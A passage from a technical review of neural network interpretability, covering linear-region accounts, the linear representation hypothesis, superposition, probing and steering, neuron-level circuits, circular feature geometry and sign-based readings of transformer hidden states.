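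Another objection is that neighbouring regions compute nearly the same function. Suppose a unit has incoming weights w, bias b and an outgoing weight v. Switching it on adds this amount to the unit it feeds:

v(w · x + b)

The formulas on either side of a boundary agree at the boundary and differ only slightly just beyond it. In the two-unit network, h₂ switches on where x₁ + x₂ = 1. At (0.7, 0.3), which lies on this line, both formulas give 0.8. Crossing one boundary in a network of many thousands of units will therefore rarely change what an activation vector means.

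According to Black and colleagues, this similarity makes it possible to combine regions into features. But if the function hardly changes across most of the regions that real inputs occupy, a single direction can keep its meaning across them. Black and colleagues accept that their approach might offer little in that case, but they doubt that it is typical, because deep networks perform much better than purely linear ones and so must be using their nonlinearities for something. The disagreement is about how much the function varies across typical inputs, which their experiments did not measure directly.

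The most important objection for current language models is that they use smooth nonlinearities. GPT-2, for example, uses GELU, which multiplies a weighted sum z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. The multiplier is 0.98 when z is 2, 0.69 when z is 0.5 and 0.31 when z is −0.5. The multiplier acts almost like an on-off gate when z is far from zero, but nearer zero it varies gradually with z, so the pattern and the magnitude are no longer separate. In the gated units of models such as Llama 3, the multiplier is a smooth function of a second weighted sum and can exceed 1.

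Black and colleagues answer that regions can have soft boundaries, citing a theory by Balestriero and Baraniuk in which an input belongs to each region with some probability. The network then applies an average of the regions' affine functions, weighted by these probabilities. This extends the mathematics, but a definite pattern no longer selects one function. Attention is also a difficulty because it multiplies activations from different tokens together, and Black and colleagues left open how to define regions for it.

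### Concepts as intersections of regions

A sparse autoencoder can produce exact on-off patterns even when the language model it analyses has none. In a ReLU autoencoder, each learned feature is on when a weighted sum of the model's activations plus a bias is positive, so the activation vectors that switch it on lie on one side of a flat boundary. These boundaries divide the model's activation vectors into regions. Unlike the regions of a ReLU network, they do not select the function that the language model computes, because researchers add the autoencoder after training.

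In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use these regions to define what it means to learn a concept. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, such as all photographs of dogs, and ask whether it matches a set that the autoencoder picks out. A single feature may activate on too many inputs, while a full on-off pattern, which specifies the state of every feature, may match too few. They therefore use the intersection of a few chosen features' regions, which contains every input that activates all of those features, regardless of the others.

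Whether such an intersection can match a concept depends on the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all its examples. For a finite dataset, Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else only if its convex hull does not touch the convex hull of the remaining data. Several features can do so if the concept's convex hull contains none of the remaining data. For example, no single line can separate a cluster of points from other clusters on all sides of it, but three lines can form a triangle around it. If the examples form a ring around another cluster, no number of features can separate them from it, because any convex region containing the ring also contains its middle. These results concern what an autoencoder could represent and don't establish which concepts training will find.

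Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of features using the F1 score, which is 1 when a region contains all of a concept's examples and nothing else. For an artificial cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU feature scored 0.405 and a combination of seven scored 0.887. The gains were less consistent on real data. Combining five features raised the score for photographs of tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, combining three features raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590.

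For 13 of 15 image and text concepts, ReLU autoencoders did best with several features rather than one. But for 12 of the 15, the best score overall came from a single feature in a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations for each input. Whether a Top-K feature is on depends on how its activation compares with the others, so its on-off state contains information about relative magnitude, and the region of inputs where it is on can have a more complex shape than one side of a flat boundary.

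In a language model, the regions often did not match the concepts people would choose. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Google's small Gemma-2-2B model and looked for features that matched the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the feature with the smallest region that covered 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The region closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. One feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed closer to representing "b near the start".

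Intersections sometimes had a clearer meaning than the features that formed them. For example, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting, while the tokens that activated both were words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Zhang and colleagues found a rule that described the shared tokens well for 31% of the intersections they examined. They found such a rule for only 1% to 4% of the sets of tokens that activated one feature but not the other. Most intersections had no good description, and some appeared to have no meaning.

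## Evidence that features are directions in activation space

The main alternative to treating regions as units of meaning is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers justify a method by assuming the hypothesis without testing it.

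### What the hypothesis claims

Let h be a layer's activation vector and v the vector for a feature. According to the hypothesis, the dot product v·h shows whether the feature is present, and replacing h with h + cv, for some positive number c, makes the network behave as if the feature were present or stronger. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the whole activation vector as a sum over features:

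h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

Here x₁ is the strength of the first feature in this input, x₂ the strength of the second, and so on. The activations must be a linear function of these strengths, but the strengths themselves can depend nonlinearly on the input.

Elhage and colleagues expect that networks will tend to represent features as directions because each layer begins with weighted sums. A unit in the next layer can pick out such a feature in one step, whereas decoding a nonlinear representation would take several layers.

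The success of a linear classifier is limited evidence that a concept is a direction, because a classifier can detect a concept even when no single vector changes it. Suppose two present-tense sentences produce the vectors (0, 0) and (0, 5), and their past-tense versions produce (1, 3) and (1, 1). A classifier that checks whether the first number is above 0.5 classifies all four correctly. But changing the tense adds (1, 3) to the first vector and (1, −4) to the second, so no single vector turns present into past for both sentences. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) draws the same distinction and counts a concept as directional only if the vectors in every such pair differ by a multiple of one fixed vector.

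Even when a feature has its own vector, the best vector for reading it (a probe) can differ from the one that induces it (a steering vector). Suppose two features have the vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1). The probe w = (1, −1) reads the first feature perfectly, because w·v₁ = 1 and w·v₂ = 0. But w equals 2v₁ − v₂, so adding it to the activations would raise the first feature's strength by 2 and lower the second's by 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the two kinds of vector also respond differently to a change of coordinates. Doubling the scale of a coordinate doubles a steering vector's entry for it but halves a probe's.

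Researchers also disagree about how general the hypothesis is. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version but not the weak one, whose defenders can always say they did not mean that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Early evidence from word vectors shows why the dataset matters. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on early tests but fewer than 30% on a larger collection.

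### Single units and random directions

A single unit is also a direction, along a coordinate axis. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether these axes are more meaningful than other directions. In a network trained on MNIST digits, they found the test images that activated a chosen unit most strongly. They then did the same for random directions, ranking the images by the dot product of each image's activation vector with a random vector.

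The images that most strongly activated a single unit had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of the digit. The images with the largest activations along a random direction also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues found the same in AlexNet, using photographs it had not seen in training. They concluded that the semantic information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

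But they judged the images by eye and looked only at the few that scored highest, so Agrawal and colleagues' warning about judging a filter by its ten strongest images applies here too. The images that score highest along any one direction may also have similar activation vectors, which would make them look alike whichever direction was chosen. And if nearly every direction looks meaningful, that appearance can't show which directions represent features. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the special status of units but gives little support to the idea that particular directions represent particular features.

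In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues scored how well each unit matched a concept instead of judging it by eye. They assembled photographs in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the labelled regions for 1,197 concepts. The score for each concept was the area where the unit's regions and the labelled regions overlapped, divided by their combined area. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

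Bau and colleagues applied this test to the 256 units of conv-5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, then multiplied the activation vectors by a random rotation matrix Q and tested the rotated coordinates. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation could not affect accuracy, because the next layer can first multiply by Qᵀ and produce exactly the original outputs.

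If one unit responds to dogs and another to cars, a 45-degree rotation produces one coordinate that responds equally to both and another that is positive for one and negative for the other. The rotation preserves all the information, but neither new coordinate detects only dogs or only cars. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), compared the best detectors for individual concepts before and after rotation. For most concepts, the original units matched the concept better than the rotated coordinates did.

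This result contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that units are no better than random directions, and it rests on firmer measurement. Bau and colleagues' threshold of 0.04 is lenient, but they report that other thresholds left the relative order of the networks unchanged. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the interpretable units of conv-5.

Bau and colleagues' result is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. It shows that many of the meaningful directions in this layer lie close to the axes of individual units. It does not show that a unit is the best direction for each concept, because they compared units with random directions, not with directions chosen to fit the concepts.

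Elhage and colleagues explain why some layers can have a privileged basis, meaning axes that features tend to align with. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a network benefits from aligning its features with its units. A transformer's hidden state has no privileged basis, since one could transform its coordinates and apply the inverse to the weights that read them without changing what the model computes. Searching for individually meaningful coordinates therefore makes more sense in a transformer's MLP blocks than in its hidden state.

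### Superposition

If each feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 4,096 units could represent at most 4,096 features. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can exceed this limit by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. Their model compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to recover the strengths:

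y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature vectors, so each output before the ReLU is the dot product of h with one feature's vector, plus a bias.

Suppose five features, A to E, share two dimensions, with vectors of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. Each active feature has strength 1, and the bias is −0.31.

| Feature | Dot product, only A active | Output | Dot product, A and C active | Output |
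|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B (72°) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C (144°) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D (216°) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E (288°) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only A is active, B and E also have positive dot products, because their vectors are only 72 degrees from A's. The bias and the ReLU remove this interference, so only A has a positive output. When A and C are both active, the sum of their vectors points towards B, so only B has a positive output, even though it is not active.

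Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active in about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active in half of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, in which features overlap but the network leaves some out,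 from full representation, in which the network represents them all.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that can fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of units could in principle represent many more features than it has units, with little interference between any two features.

Superposition explains how a unit can respond to several unrelated things even though each feature has a single direction. It also weakens the hypothesis slightly, because v·h equals the feature's strength plus interference from other features, and recovering the strength requires a nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, and say it is very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks.

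### Word pairs in the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how reading a concept relates to inducing it in a real language model. They considered only the last layer, where the mathematics is simple. The model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for every word it could produce next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ), so the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is:

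log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. The concept is linear if, in every pair, the difference between the two word vectors is a positive multiple of the same vector, g. The log-odds between the two words are then λ·g times a positive factor that depends on the pair, where λ is the model's vector for the context, so g works as a probe for the concept.

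Adding a vector s to λ to induce the concept changes the log-odds by s·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). To make the word female without also making it French, s must have a positive dot product with the male–female vector and a zero dot product with the English–French vector. The vector g for gender may not meet the second condition, because it may not be at right angles to the g for language.

To find s, Park and colleagues assumed that concepts which can vary freely of each other are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This led them to the formula:

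s = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. The formula replaces the ordinary dot product between concepts with one under which independent concepts are perpendicular. Training does not determine the ordinary angles, because stretching the word vectors and shrinking the text vectors to compensate leaves every probability unchanged.

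"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" (Park et al., 2023) tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb tenses, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For each word pair, it estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between the two words' vectors pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the word pairs matched the estimated direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

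The French–Spanish direction also separated whole passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. After the words "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the male–female vector changed it to "queen", and adding a larger multiple pushed "king" out of the top five. Adding the same vector did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

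This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because one set of word pairs was enough to find both how to read the concept and how to change it. But much of the link between reading and changing a concept follows from the formula for the last layer. Different word pairs for the same concept also share a direction, which the formula does not guarantee.

Park and colleagues' other main result, that unrelated concepts have nearly perpendicular vectors, is much less informative. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance matrix can also make vectors nearly perpendicular.

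Many concepts also have no natural opposite, so pairs cannot define them. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend the method to features such as "is an animal" and estimate vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The criticism of the orthogonality results also applies to this paper.

### Probes and steering in the middle layers

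The mathematics of the last layer does not apply to earlier layers, yet Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering usually work best in the middle of a network. In one 28-layer model, both worked best at the fifteenth layer for properties such as truthfulness, refusal and flattery. Several of the clearest nonlinear representations, by contrast, come from the last layer, and no one has explained this pattern.

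A probe's success can depend heavily on the choice of feature. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues tried to read the contents of each Othello square from the hidden states of a language model trained on the game's moves. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes that classified discs as black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes that classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time in the fourth of seven layers.

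Simple algebra accounts for the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. The disc is black if m × t = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t can compute this product. The model represents the board linearly, but in terms of player and opponent, which the first probes did not use. The hypothesis that features are directions is therefore hard to refute, because a researcher whose probe fails can always look for a better description of the feature.

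Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues (2024) strengthened a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. Other researchers have steered sentiment, toxicity and political perspective. Almost any large change to a hidden state affects the output, so the evidence depends on how specific the effect is. Park and colleagues checked specificity by measuring concepts that should not change.

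Adding a direction and removing it are also different tests. In a study of how chat models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the mean activations for one group of prompts from the mean for another. They added the resulting vector to the activations in one experiment and removed the activations' component along it in another. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the effect of adding the vector depends on its length, while the effect of removing the component along it does not. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but object to treating them as tests of the same claim.

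Linear structure is more common for some kinds of knowledge than for others. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear map could turn a language model's hidden state for a subject into the one for a related object. A linear map worked for relations such as country and capital, whose members often appear together in the training text, but not for relations such as company and chief executive, whose members seldom do. Earlier work had found that models can know both kinds of fact well, so they evidently do not need a linear relation to know a fact.

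### Circuits made of single units

If features are directions that seldom line up with units, an explanation of a language model should need fewer learned directions than units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it did not.

In the experiments, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". A circuit is the set of units that produces this behaviour. One test set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. The reverse test set the units inside the circuit to their average activations, which should destroy the preference.

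Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices in that work. First, it had used as units the coordinates of the vector that an MLP block adds to the hidden state. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, just after the nonlinearity, where the axes form a privileged basis. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second choice was the method for estimating how much each unit contributes. With a better method, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, comparable to the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed.

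They then traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this question had 257 units. They picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single unit made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

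This supports single units, as Bau and colleagues' rotation test did, but not at the expense of directions. An MLP block computes its output as a sum:

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each a is the activation of one unit, and each w is a fixed vector of weights. Every unit in the block thus adds its own direction to the hidden state, in the same form as Elhage and colleagues' sum over features. The result calls into question whether learned directions are better building blocks than the ones the model already has.

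A small circuit may also be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 units by hand, excluded 12 others from their circuits, and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. Two hundred units for singular and plural is a small share of the model but far more than one unit per feature.

### Features that need more than one direction

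The clearest counterexamples to the strong hypothesis are features whose values form a curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in separate circles in their middle layers. Yao and colleagues cite this as a case where the model computes with a two-dimensional structure that no single direction can represent.

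If the seven days are spaced equally around a circle with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Moving from Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78), while moving from Thursday to Friday adds (0, −0.87). These steps point 154 degrees apart, so adding a fixed vector cannot move every day to the next one, but rotating by 51 degrees can.

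Linear probes would not reveal the problem. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday, and the same method works for each of the other days. Seven successful probes could suggest seven separate features in superposition, since five unrelated features sharing two dimensions also form a regular polygon. The days differ from unrelated features because only one day applies at a time, neighbouring days are close in meaning, and going round the circle corresponds to counting forward. In the pentagon, neither the order of the corners nor the points between them mean anything.

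Lee and colleagues list other curved arrangements reported in 2025. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models, including Llama 3 8B, represent the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. A spiral can represent both a number's size, which increases along the curve, and a repeating property such as its last digit. Lei and Cooper found that Llama 3 70B represents the chemical elements as a spiral. Csordás and colleagues had earlier described a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion, so an activation's magnitude matters as well as its direction.

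Whether a circle refutes the hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, treats the circles as evidence against a strict version but considers the hypothesis well supported in many settings, especially in feedforward networks with ReLUs. Yao and colleagues see no conflict, because a feature can occupy a flat, two-dimensional part of activation space instead of a line. The circle for weekdays fits this looser definition, and so does the onion if it lies in a subspace of few dimensions. Under this definition, one needs to know a feature's shape as well as its location to read its value.

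### Graded or on-off

The hypothesis does not specify whether a feature has degrees. In the sum x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, each strength could be any value from 0 upwards, or only 0 or 1. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the graded reading, in which the size of the activation vector's projection onto a concept's direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. Park and colleagues' definition requires only that the differences between paired words have the same direction; they can have any length.

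Probes for yes-or-no labels can't show whether a feature varies by degree or has only two values, because they need only a threshold that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. Steering can't show this either. In the last layer, adding cs to λ changes the log-odds in proportion to c, so the output responds gradually even if the feature has only two values on ordinary text. In other layers, scaling the activations can switch later units on or off, as Black and colleagues point out, so a gradual change in strength may have an abrupt effect.

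A smooth spread of dot products on natural text would not prove that a feature is graded, because interference also produces intermediate values. In the pentagon, where every feature is either on or off, the dot product with B's direction is 1 when only B is active, 0.62 when only A and C are, and 0.31 when only A is. To show that a feature's strength carries meaning, one would have to vary it within its natural range while holding the other features fixed, and find that the input's meaning or the network's behaviour changes with it.

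## Signs, direction and length in transformer hidden states

A transformer's hidden state has no useful on-off pattern, but researchers can still separate its signs from its magnitudes, or its direction from its length. Two preprints from 2026 do this, and their results seem to conflict. In February, Vardhan and Teja found that turning hidden states by a few degrees in random directions made prediction much worse. In June, Nalagatla and colleagues binarised the last hidden state, keeping only the signs, and found that much of the model's prediction survived, although binarisation usually turns a vector by much more than a few degrees.

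### What normalisation layers remove

In most current language models, a normalisation layer rescales the hidden state before each attention or MLP block receives it. The Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h), with rms(h) = ‖h‖ / √d

Here d is the number of coordinates, g is the list of gains, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and adds a learned constant at the end. With either method, doubling h leaves the result unchanged. For example, if the gains are 1, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13).

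*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the derivative of RMSNorm without the gains, which describes the effect of a small change in h:

(√d / ‖h‖) (I − hhᵀ / ‖h‖²)

The second bracket removes the part of the change that lies along h. The first bracket divides the rest by the length of h, so a change of a given size perpendicular to h has half the effect when h is twice as long. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the vector's mean.

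The model also normalises its last hidden state before computing a score for each token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the predicted probabilities as:

p = softmax(W_U LN(h_L))

Here h_L is the last hidden state, LN is the normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights per token. Because LN removes the scale of h_L, rescaling h_L cannot change the prediction.

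Rescaling an earlier hidden state can change the direction of later ones, because each block adds its output to the hidden state as it was before normalisation. Suppose the hidden state is (4, 0) and the next block adds (0, 4). The sum, (4, 4), points 45 degrees away from the original. If the hidden state had been (8, 0), the block would have received the same normalised input and added the same (0, 4), but the sum, (8, 4), would point only about 27 degrees away. The length of a hidden state therefore determines how much its current content counts relative to what later layers add.

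*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that magnitude enters "only as a mixing ratio" when a vector is added to a hidden state to steer the model. The hidden states it examines in Qwen3-1.7B have an average length of about 1,640, so a steering vector of length 500 is about 31% as long. The average length was nearly the same whether the model answered correctly (1,665), answered wrongly (1,627) or refused (1,636), although lengths varied less among refusals. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise found that hidden states for different prompts differ mainly in direction.

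In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether the length of a hidden state carries concepts. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on the hidden states of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on hidden states scaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the unaltered states, while probes trained on length alone stayed near chance.

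Length still mattered when they steered the models. They replaced each hidden state with:

y = βr (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here r is the original length, s is a unit vector for the concept, and v is a unit vector for the part of the hidden state perpendicular to s. The number γ sets the cosine between the new state and the concept, and β changes the length without affecting the direction. Fluency was measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. At γ = 0.7, a strong intervention, a 20% increase in length gave the most fluent output in every test. Modest increases in length lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the concept.

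Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that forcing in a concept at a fixed length leaves less room for other information. The formula is consistent with this. If a hidden state starts at right angles to s, turning it to γ = 0.7 at a fixed length shrinks everything else in it to 71% of its original size. Increasing the length by 20% raises this to 86%.

### Predicting tokens from signs alone

Nalagatla and colleagues propose that signs carry the content and magnitudes carry only its strength. To test this, they replaced every coordinate of the last hidden state with its sign, +1 or −1, and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix. They did this for 200 prompts in each of four models. In a second version, they kept the signs of only the 800 coordinates with the largest magnitudes.

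| Model | Coordinates | All signs, top 1 | All signs, top 5 | 800 signs, top 1 | 800 signs, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 52% | 80% | 64% | 89% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 42% | 67% | 48.5% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 65% | 93.5% | 75.5% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 36.5% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 75.5% |

Nalagatla and colleagues call these figures next-token accuracy. The unaltered hidden state scores 100% on the same measure, so the figures seem to show how often the signs reproduce the model's own prediction, not how often that prediction is correct. If so, removing the magnitudes left the model's first choice unchanged for 37% to 65% of prompts, depending on the model, and kept it among the top five for 56% to 94%.

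A control that randomly moved the signs to different coordinates reduced the top-five score to 0%, so an arbitrary vector of +1s and −1s is not enough. But this control can't distinguish the effect of the signs from that of direction, because scrambling the signs also changes the vector's direction. The scrambled vector is nearly at right angles to the original, whereas the vector of correct signs would be only 37 degrees away if the original were Gaussian.

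Magnitude helps identify which signs to keep. Keeping only the signs of the 800 strongest coordinates improved the top-one score in every model. In Qwen3-32B it also raised the top-five score by 20 points, although it discarded 84% of the signs. For Gaussian coordinates, this selection would leave the vector 42 degrees from its original direction, slightly further than the 37 degrees from keeping all the signs. The improvement in Qwen3-32B therefore suggests that its magnitudes are more unequal than Gaussian ones, or that its weak coordinates have a disproportionately small effect on the output.

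### Detecting concepts from signs

To find the signs that belong to a concept, Nalagatla and colleagues first passed every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own, preceded only by a marker for the beginning of a text, and recorded the signs of its hidden state. For each concept, such as animals, they chose 50 example tokens. They then scored each coordinate by how differently its sign behaves for the examples and for the rest of the vocabulary:

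score = (1 + |p₁ − p₀|) / 2

Here p₁ is the share of example tokens for which the coordinate is positive, and p₀ is the same share for all other tokens. A coordinate scores 0.8 if it is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other tokens, and 0.5 if it is positive equally often for both groups.

The concept's sign pattern consists of the coordinates that score at least 0.75, each with its expected sign. The detector's score for a new token is the fraction of these coordinates that have the expected sign. The detector needs the example tokens but has no weights to train.

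Nalagatla and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a token from the concept scores higher than one from outside it. On held-out tokens, the average AUC for 153 concepts in Gemma was 0.990, while the best single feature of a sparse autoencoder scored 0.971. In models with random weights, the method found at most 11 of 175 concepts, so the sign patterns depend on training.

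The patterns also worked in running text, a harder test than single tokens, with average AUCs of 0.82 to 0.96. About 58% of the coordinates kept their expected sign in running text, and those that changed sign had small magnitudes. The patterns could also distinguish senses of a word. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the word "train" matched 93% of the vehicle pattern in a sentence about a vehicle and 45% in a sentence that used another sense. Across the four models, 69% to 83% of words with multiple senses matched the pattern better in the right context.

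With the same labelled examples, a detector that counts signs and ignores magnitudes identified toxic text almost as well as an ordinary linear probe on the full hidden states. Across eight models, the best AUC was 0.90 to 0.93 for the sign count and 0.91 to 0.95 for the probe.

Magnitudes added more when the task was to recover how strongly each feature was present. Nalagatla and colleagues repeated Elhage and colleagues' toy experiment on superposition and found that signs alone were enough to detect 88% to 100% of the features the network represented. But when they replaced every magnitude with an average, their reconstruction of the feature strengths explained only 44% to 70% as much of the variation as a reconstruction from the full vector.

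The sign of a coordinate also depends on the choice of zero point. For some analyses, Nalagatla and colleagues first subtracted each coordinate's average, computed either over single tokens or over running text. The two averages gave opposite signs for 48.5% of the coordinates. A document classifier limited to one concept from their catalogue trailed a sparse autoencoder by 5.9 points with the single-token average and by 1.8 points with the running-text average.

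It is still unclear whether the model's own coordinates have any special role. The signs of random projections preserve the angles between vectors, so the signs of randomly rotated coordinates might detect concepts as well as the signs of the original coordinates do. Nalagatla and colleagues argue that each coordinate is meaningful by itself, partly because a nonlinear classifier that could combine coordinates did no better than a linear one, but a linear classifier can combine coordinates too. They do not report repeating their tests after a random rotation, which would settle the question.

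### Flipping and restoring signs

Detecting a concept from its signs does not show that the model uses those signs. To test whether it does, Nalagatla and colleagues changed the signs while the model was running and measured the logits (scores before the softmax) of words for the concept. In one version they set the concept's coordinates to the opposite of their expected signs, and in another they set them to the expected signs. Both left every magnitude unchanged.

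Reversing the signs lowered the logits by an average of 5 to 22 points, depending on the model. For words naming countries in Gemma, the drop was 24.5 points, while flipping the same number of random coordinates lowered the logits by 4.3. The effect was clear in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and concept, but it appeared only after a few hundred coordinates were flipped. Flipping another concept's coordinates, excluding those the two concepts shared, had no more effect than flipping random ones.

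Forcing the same coordinates to their expected signs had almost no effect, so changing signs this way can suppress a concept but cannot induce it. Nalagatla and colleagues explain that the coordinates with large magnitudes already have the expected signs. If so, reversing the signs is a much larger intervention than forcing them, because reversing changes most of these coordinates, while forcing changes only the few small ones whose signs were wrong.

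The comparison is weak evidence that signs matter separately from direction, because flipping signs preserves a vector's length but changes its direction. If the flipped coordinates account for a share s of the squared length, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 1 − 2s. Flipping 500 of 2,560 coordinates of average size would turn the vector by 52 degrees. The random flips do not fully control for this, because the concept's coordinates tend to have larger magnitudes than randomly chosen ones, so flipping them turns the vector further.

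To induce a concept, Nalagatla and colleagues used a different set of signs, taken from the unembedding matrix. For each coordinate, they added the weights that lead to the concept's words and kept the sign of the total. They pushed the outputs of attention heads in the middle layers towards this pattern until the concept appeared. In 60% to 77% of trials, a second language model judged the resulting text to be about the concept and at least as fluent as the original. The procedure both corrects the signs of the chosen values and raises their magnitudes, so its success can't be attributed to the signs alone.

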